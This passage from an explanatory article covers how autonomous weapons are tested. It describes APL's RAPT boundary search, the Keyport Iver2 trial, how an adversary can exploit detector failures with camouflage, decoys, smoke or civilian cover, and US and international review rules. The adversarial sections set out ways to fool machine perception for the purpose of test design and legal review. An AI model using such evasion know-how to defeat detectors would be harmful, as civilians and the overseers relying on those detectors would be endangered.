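Sparrow and colleagues point to a precedent for approving weapons without statistical proof. Before the US military fields systems that contain explosives, analysts typically establish that the chance of a catastrophic accident is below one in a million or one in 10 million. No affordable test could show this, so they build an argument from all the available evidence. Analysts could do the same for autonomy, but an argument about a fuse can draw on known physics and chemistry, while no comparable theory explains why a network identifies an object as a missile launcher.

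In a 2023 report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, the National Academies examined the US Air Force's testing of AI. They recommended putting a senior leader in charge of this testing. They also discussed attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data or altering what its sensors detect.

*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, guidance from the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, describes comprehensive testing as unrealistic. Small changes in input often cause chaotic changes in a machine-learning system's output, and testers have no underlying theory for predicting results between the points they test. The office recommends repeated testing that continues after a system enters service. It offers a guidebook and emerging guidance,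 but says on its web page that formally approved policy is "not yet available".

### Searching for the edge of failure

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the kind of search that Sparrow and colleagues had in mind. Its Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) helps naval test ranges decide which few missions to run with a real unmanned vehicle. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version.

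RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. For example, moving an obstacle a few metres might close a channel and turn a successful mission into a collision. Such a pair of scenarios is more useful to an engineer than a scenario that is obviously hopeless, because the small difference between the two points to the cause. A search for the worst failure can waste runs on hopeless scenarios.

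The search works in five steps:

1. The tester lists what can vary, such as obstacle positions, currents and battery charge, and defines success.
2. RAPT runs the vehicle's software in simulation on an initial set of scenarios.
3. It looks for untested scenarios whose nearest tested neighbours had mixed results and which are far from any earlier run. If a share s of the neighbours succeeded, the variance of their results is s(1 − s). This is zero when they all agree and highest, at 0.25, when half succeeded.
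4. It runs those scenarios, adds the results and repeats the third step.
5. It groups the runs by result and pairs each run with its closest neighbour in a different group. The closest pairs mark the boundaries.

None of this requires a base distribution or access to the vehicle's code.

Mullins's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018), compared this search with an evenly spread set of tests on artificial problems with known boundaries. To cover 90% of the boundaries, the search needed 500 runs with two variables and 12,100 with three, while the even spread needed 1,100 and 26,200. The search needed roughly half as many runs as the even spread, but adding the third variable multiplied the number of runs by more than 20 for both methods.

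Mullins then simulated an underwater vehicle with 18 variables. The vehicle had to visit survey areas, surface to transmit data during a set period, avoid obstacles and forbidden areas, and get home before its battery ran out. The developers deliberately gave it poor decision-making so there would be failures to find. After about 850,000 valid runs with each method, the pairs the search found were only 4% to 8% closer together than those from the even spread, but the search found more of the rarer kinds of boundary.

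In one mission of a pair, the vehicle stayed safe but did not finish its surveys. Slightly shortening the period for transmitting data reversed both results, which few people would have guessed. With the shorter period, the vehicle gave up earlier on getting past a barrier and went to transmit, which saved enough energy to finish the surveys. It then got stuck between the barrier and a forbidden area, and as its battery ran down it cut through the forbidden area to get home.

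### Random errors blur the edge

The early version assumed that a scenario always gives the same result. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) added random currents and a navigation system whose position estimate slowly drifted. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in the first, stayed safe but failed its mission in the second, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule in the third. As the drift increased, the boundaries widened until RAPT classified the entire test space as boundary.

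They instead grouped runs by measurements such as the closest distance to a waypoint, rather than by pass or fail. These groups stayed stable however much the navigation drifted, because they reflected which route the vehicle chose. This helps engineers separate bad decisions from bad navigation. It is less useful for predicting whether the vehicle will enter a forbidden area, since a vehicle can make the same sensible decision every time and still drift into one.

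Another experiment in Mullins's dissertation is more worrying for learned perception. He made an artificial system give wrong results at random throughout the test space instead of only near its boundaries. Each stray failure looked like a boundary and attracted more tests. The search's advantage fell steeply as the error rate rose from zero to 10%, though the search still beat evenly spread tests. A detector that fails on scattered, apparently unrelated images would behave much like this artificial system.

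### Ten missions at Keyport

In November 2017, the laboratory tested RAPT's predictions in the water at a US Navy range in Keyport, Washington. The vehicle was an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped craft about a metre and a half long. The team had time for only 24 runs. They chose five pairs of scenarios from about 120,000 simulated missions, and each pair tested one decision.

Before the trial, the team simulated another 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario. Some scenarios turned out to be near boundaries that the main search had missed. The team prepared spare versions of two pairs, with the scenarios moved further apart.

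They needed them. The tide data bore almost no relation to the actual currents, and the vehicle didn't travel at the simulated speed.

| Decision tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Head for a waypoint close to a forbidden area | Matched the simulation |
| Abandon a waypoint when a forbidden area is too close | Predicted difference appeared, but the rest of the route changed |
| Leave the surveys early to transmit data | Predicted difference appeared only after the team changed the time allowed for transmitting |
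| Return to an unfinished survey after transmitting | Predicted difference appeared only after the team reduced the starting battery charge |
| Transmit before surveying | Matched, but bad weather allowed only one attempt |

Three of the five predictions held without adjustment. With only five predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The team had also picked the pairs partly because they seemed easy to reproduce, and had left out boundaries caused by intermittent software faults because testing those would have taken too long. Still, Mullins knew of no earlier study that had taken tests from this kind of search into the field, and most of the problems came from the tide data and the vehicle's speed rather than the search.

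The trial didn't test perception, because the Iver2 had no sonar for detecting obstacles. The team replaced the obstacles with forbidden areas on a map and had a simulated sonar "detect" them. The Iver2 also wasn't a weapon and had no targets to recognise. RAPT showed that a search can find informative tests of a vehicle's decisions. It is an open question whether a search could do the same for a network that distinguishes a tank from a tractor, and the experiment with random errors is a reason for doubt.

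### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Car testers often don't know the base distribution, but they can usually assume that one exists. Jaywalkers cross North Mill Avenue at some rate, and that rate doesn't rise because a car's detector is bad at seeing them. In war, an enemy might make a situation more common because the detector fails in it. Suppose a tarpaulin pattern makes a detector mistake a missile launcher for a lorry, and ordinary lorries carry that pattern once in a million encounters. A tester using civilian traffic as the base distribution would count this as a one-in-a-million failure. If the enemy finds out and covers 30% of its launchers this way, the failure becomes 300,000 times as common. Importance-sampling weights calculated before the war would not have accounted for that increase.

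An enemy can also make a weapon much more dangerous to civilians by moving among them, without changing how anything looks. Suppose a detector flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On a test set with 10,000 of each, it flags 9,500 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so 99% of its alerts are correct. If the enemy then moves into a town where 100 of 20,000 vehicles are military, the detector flags 95 of those and 199 civilian vehicles. About two thirds of its alerts are now for civilian vehicles, even though its error rates are the same.

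Some conditions remain outside the enemy's control, such as the weather and much of what civilians do. Testers could give those a base distribution, although war changes civilian behaviour too, as people flee or travel at night. Let n stand for these conditions and e for whatever the enemy chooses. A sensible quantity to estimate is the failure probability under the enemy's best choice:

max over e of Σ p₀(n) · [the weapon fails under n and e]

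Suppose tests show that a detector fails 1% of the time against camouflage netting, 4% against decoys and 20% against smoke. A tester who considers the three equally likely would report an average of 8.3%, but an enemy who knows these figures will use smoke. If engineers then cut the failure rate against smoke to 2%, the enemy will switch to decoys. The repair therefore reduces the worst case from 20% to 4%, counting only the tricks that the testers thought of.

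Combat data can't fill the gap because there is so little of it. By the 3/n rule, 300 engagements without a mistaken attack would show only that the rate of mistaken attacks is below about 1%, and only if the engagements were independent and the enemy kept the same tactics. Examples of the people who most need protection, such as surrendering or wounded soldiers, are likely to be even scarcer.

Weapons have one advantage over cars, which is that they can often hold fire when perception is uncertain. A car on a freeway has no completely safe response to uncertainty, because braking can cause a crash. Holding fire protects civilians if the system can detect its own uncertainty, but a network may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. It is also a poor option for a system that defends a ship against missiles.

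### What a worst-case search leaves out

Falsification and boundary searches don't need a base distribution, so the tester can play the enemy, look for the worst conditions and fix the failures they find. These searches can reveal a trick before the enemy finds it and show commanders where not to use a weapon. They can also measure how much effort a trick takes, as Julian and colleagues did with pixel brightness. Effort matters because a detector that fails only when the enemy repaints every vehicle is better than one that a single tarpaulin can fool.

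But nearly every detector will fail under some conditions, as will every soldier, so finding a failure doesn't settle whether to use the weapon. Testers need error rates to make Davidovic and Regan's comparison with a human, and would need them to check any minimum accuracy of the kind that Kwik and van Engers's rule requires. A commander who must weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain also needs some idea of how likely a mistake is. A worst-case search doesn't provide error rates or the likelihood of a mistake unless the tester assigns probabilities to the conditions, at least to those the enemy doesn't control.

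The search also needs a requirement that a computer can check. "Stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline" is easy to score, but "Do not attack anyone who is surrendering" is harder because someone has to decide what counts as surrender in every simulated scene. The rule against attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm depends on the value of the target at that moment, which isn't visible in an image. *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026), a presentation on the law of armed conflict, identifies a general problem, which is that developers struggle to turn abstract legal principles into concrete specifications, and reviews can overlook important factors as a result. A weapon could pass millions of simulated tests of a requirement that omits the legal rules that are hardest to specify.

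### What the rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The requirements described here come from the 2023 version and may change with the update.

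The Pentagon requires extensive testing of every weapon. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the weapons are exempt (Army Recognition, *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic tests showing that a system works as intended against adaptive adversaries who use countermeasures, and for new tests when the system changes. Commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and comply with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

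The policy recognises that the enemy chooses some of the conditions. Even the 2012 version listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The policy does not set a maximum failure rate or a number of tests. Officials can therefore judge each weapon on its merits, but two review panels could also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either breaking the rules.

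International law adds a separate legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". It doesn't specify a testing method. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Davidovic and Regan point out that a weapon's software may change so much that the weapon is in effect new and needs testing again. Frequent retraining would make it hard to tell when that has happened.

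Failure-seeking tests fit naturally into a legal review because reviewers must determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited "in some" circumstances. A single confirmed failure can identify circumstances in which a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and the reviewers can then forbid its use in them. This restriction works only if operators can recognise those circumstances before launch and the enemy can't create them afterwards.
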